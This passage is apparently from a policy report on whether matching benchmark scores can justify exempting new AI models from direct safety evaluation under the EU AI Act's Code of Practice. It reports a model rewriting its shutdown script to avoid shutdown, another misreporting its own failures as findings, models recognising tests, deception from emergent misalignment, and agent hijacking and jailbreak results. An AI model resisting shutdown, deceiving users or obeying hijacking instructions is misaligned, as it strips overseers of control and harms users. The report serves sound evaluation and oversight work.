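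Comparing scores is much easier when one company runs both models than when it relies on a competitor's published score. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, found in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. One company might compare its model with novices using the internet, and another with PhD scientists. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model improves people's ability to do biological work.

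The problem extends beyond biology. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results from leaderboards, developers and other sources. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to check it against. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 52% of these the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold didn't account for the size of each test.

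Reuel and colleagues also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Developers were worse than outsiders at reporting these settings. When NIST introduced draft guidance in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

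A published score is therefore useful mainly as a check on the developer's own work. If a competitor reports 45% for its model and the developer gets 30% when it tests the same version, one of them has probably made a mistake or used different settings, and the developer should find out which before comparing any scores.

The AI Office may eventually make comparing models easier. It has hired a group of organisations to help monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, and SecureBio is developing the biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). If the Office kept the evaluation questions private and ran every signatory's models on them under the same conditions, it could compare two companies' models without relying on either company's scores.

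## How well benchmark scores predict dangerous capability

Suppose the developer in the virology example ran both models under identical conditions on thousands of questions, and the true gap between their scores is zero. The developer still has to show that the two models would be equally useful to someone trying to make a pathogen. Equal scores are some evidence of this, since benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together and models that match on a few tests usually come close on others. But most general benchmarks contain very little about dangerous work, and models with equal scores can perform differently on long, practical tasks.

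### Why a few numbers can summarise many scores

Researchers who study this start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the columns were unrelated, a model's maths score would give no clue to its coding score. In fact they are closely related, and a single number g for each model can reproduce much of the table:

score of model m on benchmark i ≈ average score on i + w(i) × g(m)

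The weight w(i) measures how strongly benchmark i depends on g. A common method, principal component analysis, calculates g so that it accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then calculates a second number to account for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Psychologists have analysed human intelligence tests in similar ways for more than a century.

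*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 open models from 21 families, using benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. One number accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three accounted for about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the scores, the second emphasised maths and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. The paper cites two earlier studies, one in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation and another in which three factors explained 82%.

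Ruan and colleagues also measured how simple benchmark scores relate to performance on agent tasks in models weaker than GPT-3.5, and used that relationship to predict GPT-4's performance accurately. This is good evidence for similarity claims, because agent tasks are closer to a real cyber-attack than multiple-choice questions are. They also hypothesised that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training computation into ability. If so, two models whose benchmark scores reduce to the same few numbers should be about equally capable, whoever built them.

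### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a current version of such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

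A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope, a, is 0.1, a model 10 points above that should score about 73%. Since many models have scores on several benchmarks, the method can put all the models on one scale and compare two that nobody has run on the same test.

Epoch AI also checked how closely 17 benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths, and 0.68 for those in different categories. The index's correlation with individual benchmarks had a median of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.46. The median is inflated because those benchmarks are part of the index.

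### How much a correlation leaves open

A correlation of 0.73 sounds high, but it leaves much room for two models to differ. If two models have the same score on one benchmark, the typical gap between them on another shrinks to √(1 − r²) of what it would be for two models picked at random, where r is the correlation:

| Correlation | Typical gap that remains |
| --- | --- |
| 0.46 | 89% |
| 0.73 | 68% |
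| 0.90 | 44% |

So matching on one benchmark removes only about a third of the typical gap on another when the correlation is 0.73.

For a similarity claim, even these figures are probably too generous. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from many years inflates correlations. One measure in its data covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. A developer making a similarity claim compares two models that are close together. If the scores in a narrower group vary only a fraction u as much as in the full set, the correlation falls to

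r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If benchmark scores and dangerous capability have a correlation of 0.90 across the full set of models, the correlation falls to about 0.38 in a group whose scores vary a fifth as much. A benchmark that easily separates a 2019 model from a 2025 one may therefore be of little use for comparing last year's model with this year's.

There is also some doubt about what the common number measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for model size. Two models of the same size could then get similar values even if one had trained on far more biology.

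Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns beyond general capability. Across the 39 benchmarks the index then covered, the first number accounted for only about half the variation. Ruan and colleagues' figure was probably higher because their benchmarks were less varied. In a second, much weaker pattern, models were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced maths. The five models that fit this pattern best were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five that fit it least were all from OpenAI.

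Epoch AI offers two explanations for why benchmark scores move together. There may be one underlying ability, so that improving it makes a model better at everything. Or there may be many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Both explanations predict similar benchmark data, but only the first gives a reason to rely on benchmark similarity. If developers have to work on each ability separately, a developer that adds a large amount of virology data to its next model could make the model much better at virology while hardly changing its general score. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the second explanation.

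A total score can hide differences in specific capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Newer versions have since overtaken both models. The 2-point gap in the total may also mean very little. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models and found substantial measurement noise in aggregate scores.

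### What general benchmarks leave out

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how much popular benchmarks have to do with the risks that European rules cover. They took 194,955 questions from six general benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, and sorted them by the 13 capabilities and 9 propensities in the Code. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the sorting, after the researchers had checked it against expert labels on a sample of 597 questions and found substantial agreement. They then decided which capabilities and propensities could contribute to each of the four main risks:

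| Risk | Questions with some connection | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge and reasoning about these threats |
| Cyber-attacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
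| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 on autonomy or self-reasoning |

The 88% for manipulation is misleading because most of it comes from factual questions that the researchers linked to a model's tendency to make things up. A model that gets a history date wrong is not necessarily good at manipulating voters.

By contrast, even the 0.4% figure for loss of control overstates the coverage. Of the 844 questions, 813 came under "misalignment", and Prandi and colleagues found that these were mostly philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. Another 15 were about pursuing goals or seeking power. The AI judge found no questions in the six benchmarks on evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI research. It may have missed a few, but even ten times as many relevant questions would be a tiny share of the total.

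The study shows that a developer can't use a general index in place of good tests of dangerous abilities, which fits the Code's requirement that benchmarks be relevant to the risk. It doesn't rule out that such tests exist, because it left out specialist tests, such as the virology questions, and benchmarks of pure coding skill.

Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's agent results from tests that had nothing to do with agents, so supporters of similarity claims could argue that a test doesn't have to be about a danger to predict it. But the researchers could check their prediction because agent benchmarks existed. Where there is no good measure of a dangerous ability, such as hiding actions from human supervisors, nobody can calculate how closely general scores track it.

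### Tied on the index, unequal at work

Epoch AI has also compared index scores with performance on real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the criteria they would use for an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had similar index scores, and both averaged 65% on these tasks.

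*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the comparison in November, after newer versions of the two models came out. The new versions were again roughly tied on the index, this time at the top, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the criteria and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In October, the older versions, whose index scores were also nearly equal, had done equally well on the work.

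Some of that gap may be due to chance, because the October round had only 11 tasks. The tasks are also ordinary office work, which may be a poor guide to how useful a model would be for building a weapon. Still, the models' mistakes suggest which skills short questions don't test. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that need judgement. Anyone using a model for a long and dangerous project would also need it to notice when something had gone wrong.

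### From virology questions to a laboratory

The most direct evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly gave 77 of them AI models and internet access, and the other 76 internet access without AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

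The researchers had picked these models for their results on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and leading models were by then outperforming experts on such tests. In the laboratory, they made little measurable difference:

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

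Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close. Participants with AI also got further on average, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Beginners may also not have used the models to their full capability, since 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

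Several factors likely explain why high scores didn't lead to much more success. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task.

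The trial suggests that much of a model's usefulness to a beginner depends on skills that a virology test doesn't measure, such as explaining a procedure or working out from a photo what went wrong. Two models that both score 45% could easily differ in those skills, but the trial didn't compare models, so it can't show such a difference directly.

Trials would be a very expensive way to find out. Suppose 6% of novices complete the core tasks with last year's model and 12% would with this year's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 350 novices for each model, or more than four times as many people as in the 2025 trial.

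### How equal averages hide unequal danger

In the trial, more than half of each group completed the cell culture task, but very few people completed all three core tasks. When every step of a project must succeed, the hardest steps largely determine the outcome, but a benchmark average usually weights every question equally.

Suppose a virology test has 100 questions. Ninety are about background knowledge that a determined person could look up, and ten are about fixing problems that usually stop a novice:

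| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background questions correct (of 90) | 43 | 37 |
| Critical questions correct (of 10) | 2 | 8 |
| Total score | 45% | 45% |
| Chance of solving three critical problems in a row | 0.8% | 51% |

The last row is the cube of each model's success rate on the critical problems (0.2³ = 0.008 and 0.8³ = 0.512), which assumes that the problems are independent and that the user has no other way around them. The new model is slightly worse at background knowledge but solves four times as many of the critical problems. It is therefore 64 times as likely to succeed at a project that requires solving three of them, yet the developer could truthfully report that the two models have the same score.

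The developer could avoid this by reporting scores on the critical questions separately, but it would need many more than ten such questions, and experts would have to decide in advance which steps are critical. This is much of the work that a direct evaluation requires.

### Adding tests of specific harms

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren proposes combining two kinds of test. Capability triggers identify generally powerful models, and safety benchmarks then check for specific harmful outputs and behaviour. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position. It is meant to help decide which models count as having systemic risk and therefore need more scrutiny, whereas a similarity claim is used to reduce scrutiny.

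The same combination would still improve a similarity claim. A developer would have to show that the new model matches the reference model both in general capability and on tests built for the particular risk, with biologists designing the tests for biological risk. Evaluators would then be much less likely to miss a model that had improved only at virology.

The available safety benchmarks are uneven, however. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and notes that many benchmarks cover very narrow topics or use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. Some benchmarks, such as MLCommons' AILuminate, measure how well a model resists dangerous requests rather than what it can do. Prandi and colleagues also cite research finding that general capability and scale often explain high scores on safety benchmarks. Where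 that is true, a safety benchmark adds little information beyond what a general capability benchmark provides.

### From cyber benchmarks to a real browser

Vanschoren considers cybersecurity a fairly mature field for benchmarks. It is also easier to test safely against a real target, because evaluators can attack a copy of the software on their own computers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe such a test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. The model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

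On cyber benchmarks, the best open-weight model scores about the same as the best proprietary models from six to seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This lag does not show that open-weight models are safe, since GLM 5.3 was behind the leaders and still broke into a browser with more than 200 million users.

The Firefox test shows that one model can attack real software, but not how closely benchmark scores predict such attacks. Evaluators could test this by giving several models with nearly equal cyber scores the same software and budget and counting how often each succeeds. Nearly equal success rates would be much better evidence that models with similar scores are similarly capable of cyber-attacks. The number of real attacks would also depend on who uses a model and how quickly defenders install fixes.

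### Ruling out danger is easier than showing equality

A developer can use a benchmark score to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, or that it is no more dangerous than another model. The first argument is often sound if the test covers something an attacker needs and evaluators have made a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities. If a model fails nearly every virology question even with good tools, many attempts and extra training, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through the harder work in a laboratory. The novice trial supports this, because models that did very well on written tests gave only modest help in practice, and a model that does badly on those tests would presumably give less.

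A low general benchmark score isn't enough to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game Go and could do nothing else, and a model trained mainly on biology could similarly be strong in biology and weak in other areas.

The second argument is much weaker when the reference model is close to being dangerous. Suppose that real danger could be measured on a scale from 0 to 100, that anything above 60 is unacceptable, and that benchmark scores predict a model's position with a typical error of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chances are:

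| New model | Predicted danger | Chance that it is really above 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores far below the danger level | 30 | 0.1% |
| Matches another company's model, which evaluators placed at 55 | 55 | 31% |
| Matches the developer's own earlier model, also placed at 55 | 55 | 20% |

The second and third models both match an acceptable reference model but still have a substantial chance of being unacceptable. The third model's chance is lower because models from the same developer probably have similar strengths and weaknesses, as the pattern among Claude models suggests. The table assumes that the prediction errors for the developer's two models have a correlation of 0.8, which reduces the typical error from 10 points to 6. The reduction would be smaller if the developer had changed its training data substantially between the two models.

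A developer whose model scores near the danger level needs direct tests of the critical steps, even if the score closely matches the reference model's. If the model scores far below that level, the low score is a good argument on its own, and a reference model adds little. The Code doesn't distinguish between these cases. A developer with a very weak model can't use the similarity exemption until it finds a qualifying reference model, while a developer whose reference model was barely acceptable may still qualify.

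## Checking for differences that benchmarks miss

A new model that scores no higher than its reference has met only one of the three conditions in Appendix 2.2 of the Code. The other two don't involve scores. Samwald and colleagues also require that:

- the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different "systemic risk scenario" for the new model
- there are no known differences in characteristics such as architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased

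### New ways to cause harm

A scenario is a way a risk could turn into actual harm. In biology, for example, a student with access to a university laboratory might ask the model why a virus won't grow. Suppose this year's model scores 45% on the virology test, the same as last year's, but can also operate laboratory robots. Someone who lacks the manual skill for laboratory work could now have a robot do it. This scenario is materially different, so the new model fails the check even though its score hasn't changed.

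*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contains an example from cybersecurity. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body and part of NIST.) Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at such work, scored 24%. UK AISI and CAISI also tested both models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, but Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released models, all proprietary, had done that in earlier tests.

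The network had no active defenders, and the model began with a foothold inside it. Even so, it had become realistic for somebody to download a model and have it attack a small, badly protected company from start to finish, which is not apparent from an average score of 17 steps out of 32.

The Code lets developers decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both choices are appropriate. A developer whose scenarios are as vague as "a terrorist uses the model to make a virus" will never find a new scenario, because that description fits every capable model.

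### What counts as known

The word "known" is a weak point in the other condition because the rule, read literally, rewards companies for not looking for differences. Suppose two companies each have an update with an unchanged virology score. One spends a week testing whether its update deceives users more often than the old model did, and finds that it does. That company now has a known difference to explain, while the other, which didn't run the test, has nothing to explain.

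The Code addresses this with a safety margin for uncertainty, which applies to this test as well as to scores but, oddly, not to the scenario test. But nobody can say how wide the margin should be for a tendency that nobody has measured. The only workable approach seems to be to treat an unexamined characteristic as a possible difference until there is some evidence about it.

Signatories must also evaluate the new model and its safeguards themselves, so they have less room for ignorance than the wording suggests. They are more likely to lack information about the reference model. Last year's model, for example, may never have been tested for deception, or may have been tested only with last year's methods. A company that makes an informal similarity claim outside the Code has no such duty to evaluate either model.

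"Other reasonable grounds" can include events unrelated to test scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from the company's previous rating of "very low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Close scores, different safeguards

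Government tests provide some of the best evidence that similar models can differ in safety. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker gives malicious instructions to someone else's AI agent. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

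These figures don't fully separate safety from capability, because the best American model was also well ahead of DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on software and cyber tasks. But one of the American models performed at about V3.1's level across 13 benchmarks, and a gap between 94% and 8% is hard to attribute to capability.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a closer match:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
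| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74.5% | 73.5% | 79.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% |
| PortBench (moving software to another programming language) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% |

On the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were never more than 2.1 points apart. Yet GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking better than the other open-weight models that CAISI tested, and it answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models. More worryingly, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were half a point apart on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, but GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models did.

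Part of that difference comes from how CAISI set up the tests. It ran the American models with the filters the public gets, and the Chinese models without added filters, as they would run on a user's own computers. This fairly compares what people can use, but it doesn't show how much the underlying models differ. The biology test measured how willingly and fully a model answered, without checking whether the answers were right.

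GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on whether a request looked malicious. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks and stated no malicious purpose. A developer that tested only the first kind of request would have thought the model's safeguards were quite good.

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and the commerce secretary announced the 2025 results by declaring that American AI dominates. A similar finding from an evaluator hired by DeepSeek is therefore useful. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro was less capable than the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five risk areas it tested. The model was better than its predecessor at avoiding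 persuasion on harmful topics, but still clearly worse than the other models. If a developer used the strongest of those models as its reference for manipulation, DeepSeek's model could pass on capability and still fail the known-difference test.

### Small training changes, large changes in behaviour

The models in those comparisons came from different companies, but unexpected differences can also appear when a developer fine-tunes its own model. Researchers have found that a narrow change in training can affect a model's behaviour in almost every area, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

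Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. In some answers, the models told users to electrocute themselves or argued for wiping out humanity. As Giordani (2025) explains in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code or on similar insecure code presented as teaching material. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the models may have responded to the intention that the examples implied.

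Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a much larger experiment. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, which gave them 104 altered models. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items, leaving out any that overlapped with the subject of the training. For each behaviour, they calculated

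shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now behaves badly every time. They also tested each model's science knowledge, school mathematics and ability to follow instructions. In six of the eight models, average capability moved by no more than 1.7 points:

| Model | Change in capability | Average shift | Shift in deception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
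| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.7 points | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.0 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.3 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.6 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | +0.2 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

If a developer used these capability tests with a 2-point margin and ignored sampling error, all six models would look like their originals. Gemma 4 31B is the most troubling case. Its capability hardly changed and its answers stayed as coherent as before, but a shift of 0.43 would have raised its rate of deception from, say, 50% of the tests to about 71%. Several other models became noticeably less coherent, so a reader might have suspected a problem.

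For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same questions with good answers. These copies barely shifted, so the bad answers caused the shifts in the first copies, rather than fine-tuning itself. The study's main weaknesses are that AI models judged most of the behaviour and that each combination had only one training run.

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but a company could cause the same effect by accident. Domingues and colleagues cite other studies in which the effect came from incorrect advice, from models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks, and even from data that looked harmless. This is a problem for similarity claims because a lightly fine-tuned update is the kind of model that a developer would expect to exempt from direct safety evaluation.

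The same training had almost no effect on Qwen3.8 27B. A possible reason is its unusual architecture, as the fine-tuning method left some components unchanged in 48 of the model's 64 layers. Architecture is on the Code's list of differences, and it can affect how easily later training changes a model's behaviour.

### One model sold as two products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are an extreme case of equal capability because they are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. With the safeguards off, the two would get the same score on any benchmark, apart from random variation. Opening Mythos to the public would therefore increase the risk without changing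 its benchmark scores.

The safeguards on Mythos are currently looser, but Anthropic vets Mythos's users. Which product is riskier in practice depends largely on how well it does so.

For the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran its main risk evaluations on Mythos. Mythos was the right choice for the same reason outside evaluators need the version with the fewest safeguards.

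Leaving the safeguards on during a benchmark causes a different problem, because they can make a model look weaker than it is. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reported from Anthropic's own results that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable's cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cyber-attacks, so the lower score didn't mean that Fable was a weaker model.

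Safeguards can also change after release while the model stays the same. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some risky topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went offline after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that the model returned in July with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests, though it still barred virology and toxicology. A developer that used Fable 5 as its reference in June would have compared its model with safeguards that were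 no longer in place by August.

### What changes when a developer releases the weights

People who download a model run it without the developer's filters and can train away its refusals. CAISI tested only what people could achieve with prompts, so it treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easy those models are to misuse.

Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without the filters. When the model was about to be shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without the filters and in 12% with them. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the biggest gain in biology. People who download the model lose these gains because the filters don't come with it.

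The model's affordances also change, because the new owner decides which tools it can use, how much computing power it gets and how many copies run at once. The developer can't repair copies that people already have, whereas Anthropic could give Fable 5 a new filter. Defenders benefit from some of the same freedom, because they can run the model on their own machines and build safety tools around it.

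The Code's list of risk sources includes release strategy and how easily people can remove a model's guardrails. Publishing the weights is therefore a known difference from a hosted reference model, even if the parameters are identical. The comparison is fairer when both models are open-weight and the developer tests both without outside filters.

DeepSeek adopted a similar principle in December 2026. Under its new policy, approval to offer a model online doesn't count as approval to release its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before any open-weight release, the company will remove the external filters and test the model again for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological dangers, manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reported that the policy also distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that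 is also inclined to.

### Comparing answers one by one

A developer can look for hidden differences without paying for a full evaluation, and the cheapest check uses answers it already has. Instead of comparing only the totals, it counts how often the two models are right or wrong on the same questions. Some agreement will occur by chance, so statisticians often use a measure called Cohen's kappa:

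κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that each get 45% right would agree on about 50.5% of the virology questions (0.45² + 0.55²). If last year's and this year's models agree on 90%, κ is 0.80, and they probably have much the same strengths. If they agree on only 60%, κ is 0.19, and they have little in common apart from their overall score. The developer should also run the old model twice, because even two runs of the same model won't agree perfectly.

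This check is sensitive enough to detect differences between a model and a compressed copy of it, as Singh's data showed. It also works on a competitor's proprietary model if the developer can ask it the questions. But it can't detect differences that the questions don't cover. For example, Fable and Mythos would agree almost perfectly on a virology test run with the safeguards off.

### Looking inside both models

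Researchers can also feed the same text to two models and compare their internal activity. This is easiest with a model and its fine-tuned version, because each part of one corresponds to a part of the other. Models trained separately by different companies lack this correspondence. Researchers also need access to both models' parameters, which usually rules out a competitor's proprietary model.

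Emergent misalignment is a good example of what this can find. Several of the studies that Domingues and colleagues review trace the effect to a few patterns of internal activity that fine-tuning has strengthened, which together resemble a badly behaved character. Researchers can change the model's behavior by turning these patterns up or down. A developer could check whether its own update had strengthened them.

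Measuring how much the parameters have changed would be a poor substitute, because researchers have produced emergent misalignment with one of the smallest adjustments that fine-tuning allows. Researchers also have rival explanations of the effect, which nobody has yet tested against each other on the same models. Comparing internals is therefore most useful for a problem researchers have already studied. If the comparison reveals an unfamiliar pattern, the developer may not be able to tell whether it is dangerous.

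### Letting an AI search for problems

In an automated audit, an AI system invents situations or attacks, watches how the model responds and adjusts its next attempt. Anthropic's free tool, Petri, does this for behaviour in general. CAISI's private system does it for agent hijacking, and its results for GLM-5.2 show why adapting the attacks can work better than using a fixed list.

CAISI first tried 31 publicly available attacks. None hijacked GLM-5.2, so that test could not show whether any other model was more resistant. CAISI then used the automated search to tailor attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American proprietary ones.

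CAISI had found the same problem with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which resisted published attacks but not new ones designed for it. Developers often reuse the previous year's attacks to test a new model. If the model has learned to resist those attacks, it will look safer than it is.

An audit of this kind finds only what it searches for. CAISI's search covered one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so it provides little evidence about other tasks or delivery methods. As with benchmarks, both models must also be given the same number of attempts for a fair comparison.

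### Testing tendencies directly

General benchmarks contain few questions about how a model tends to behave, so a developer may need to build a separate test for each tendency. The developer puts both models in situations where they could deceive someone or resist being shut down, and counts how often they do. The shutdown test on DeepSeek V4 Pro is an example.

Rare behaviour is difficult to catch this way. If a model misbehaves at rate r, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is 37% for a rate of 1% and 100 tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, a developer needs about 3/r tests, or 300 at a rate of 1% and 3,000 at a rate of 0.1%. A popular model is used in so many conversations that even a rate of 0.1% could mean thousands of incidents a day.

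A short test can still signal that a model has changed. Domingues and colleagues compared their full set of tests with the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. Results on the eight questions tracked the overall size of the change well (rank correlation 0.84) but were a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of zero on the short test, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

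Concordia AI saw frequent signs that DeepSeek's model recognised the shutdown test, and advises caution about the results. Other models misbehave only in response to a particular kind of prompt. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which models treated for emergent misalignment passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when given such prompts.

Developers therefore have reason to combine several kinds of evidence about propensity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to think that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its current models, and only one of them is experience with earlier models. The others come from deliberately training models to be misaligned, examining how the current models were trained, and assessing those models directly. Anthropic also warns that propensities might change suddenly with scale. A developer knows how much larger its new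 model is than the old one, so it can investigate the effects of a substantial increase even when both models score 45% on the virology test.

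## Arguing that a release adds little to what is already available

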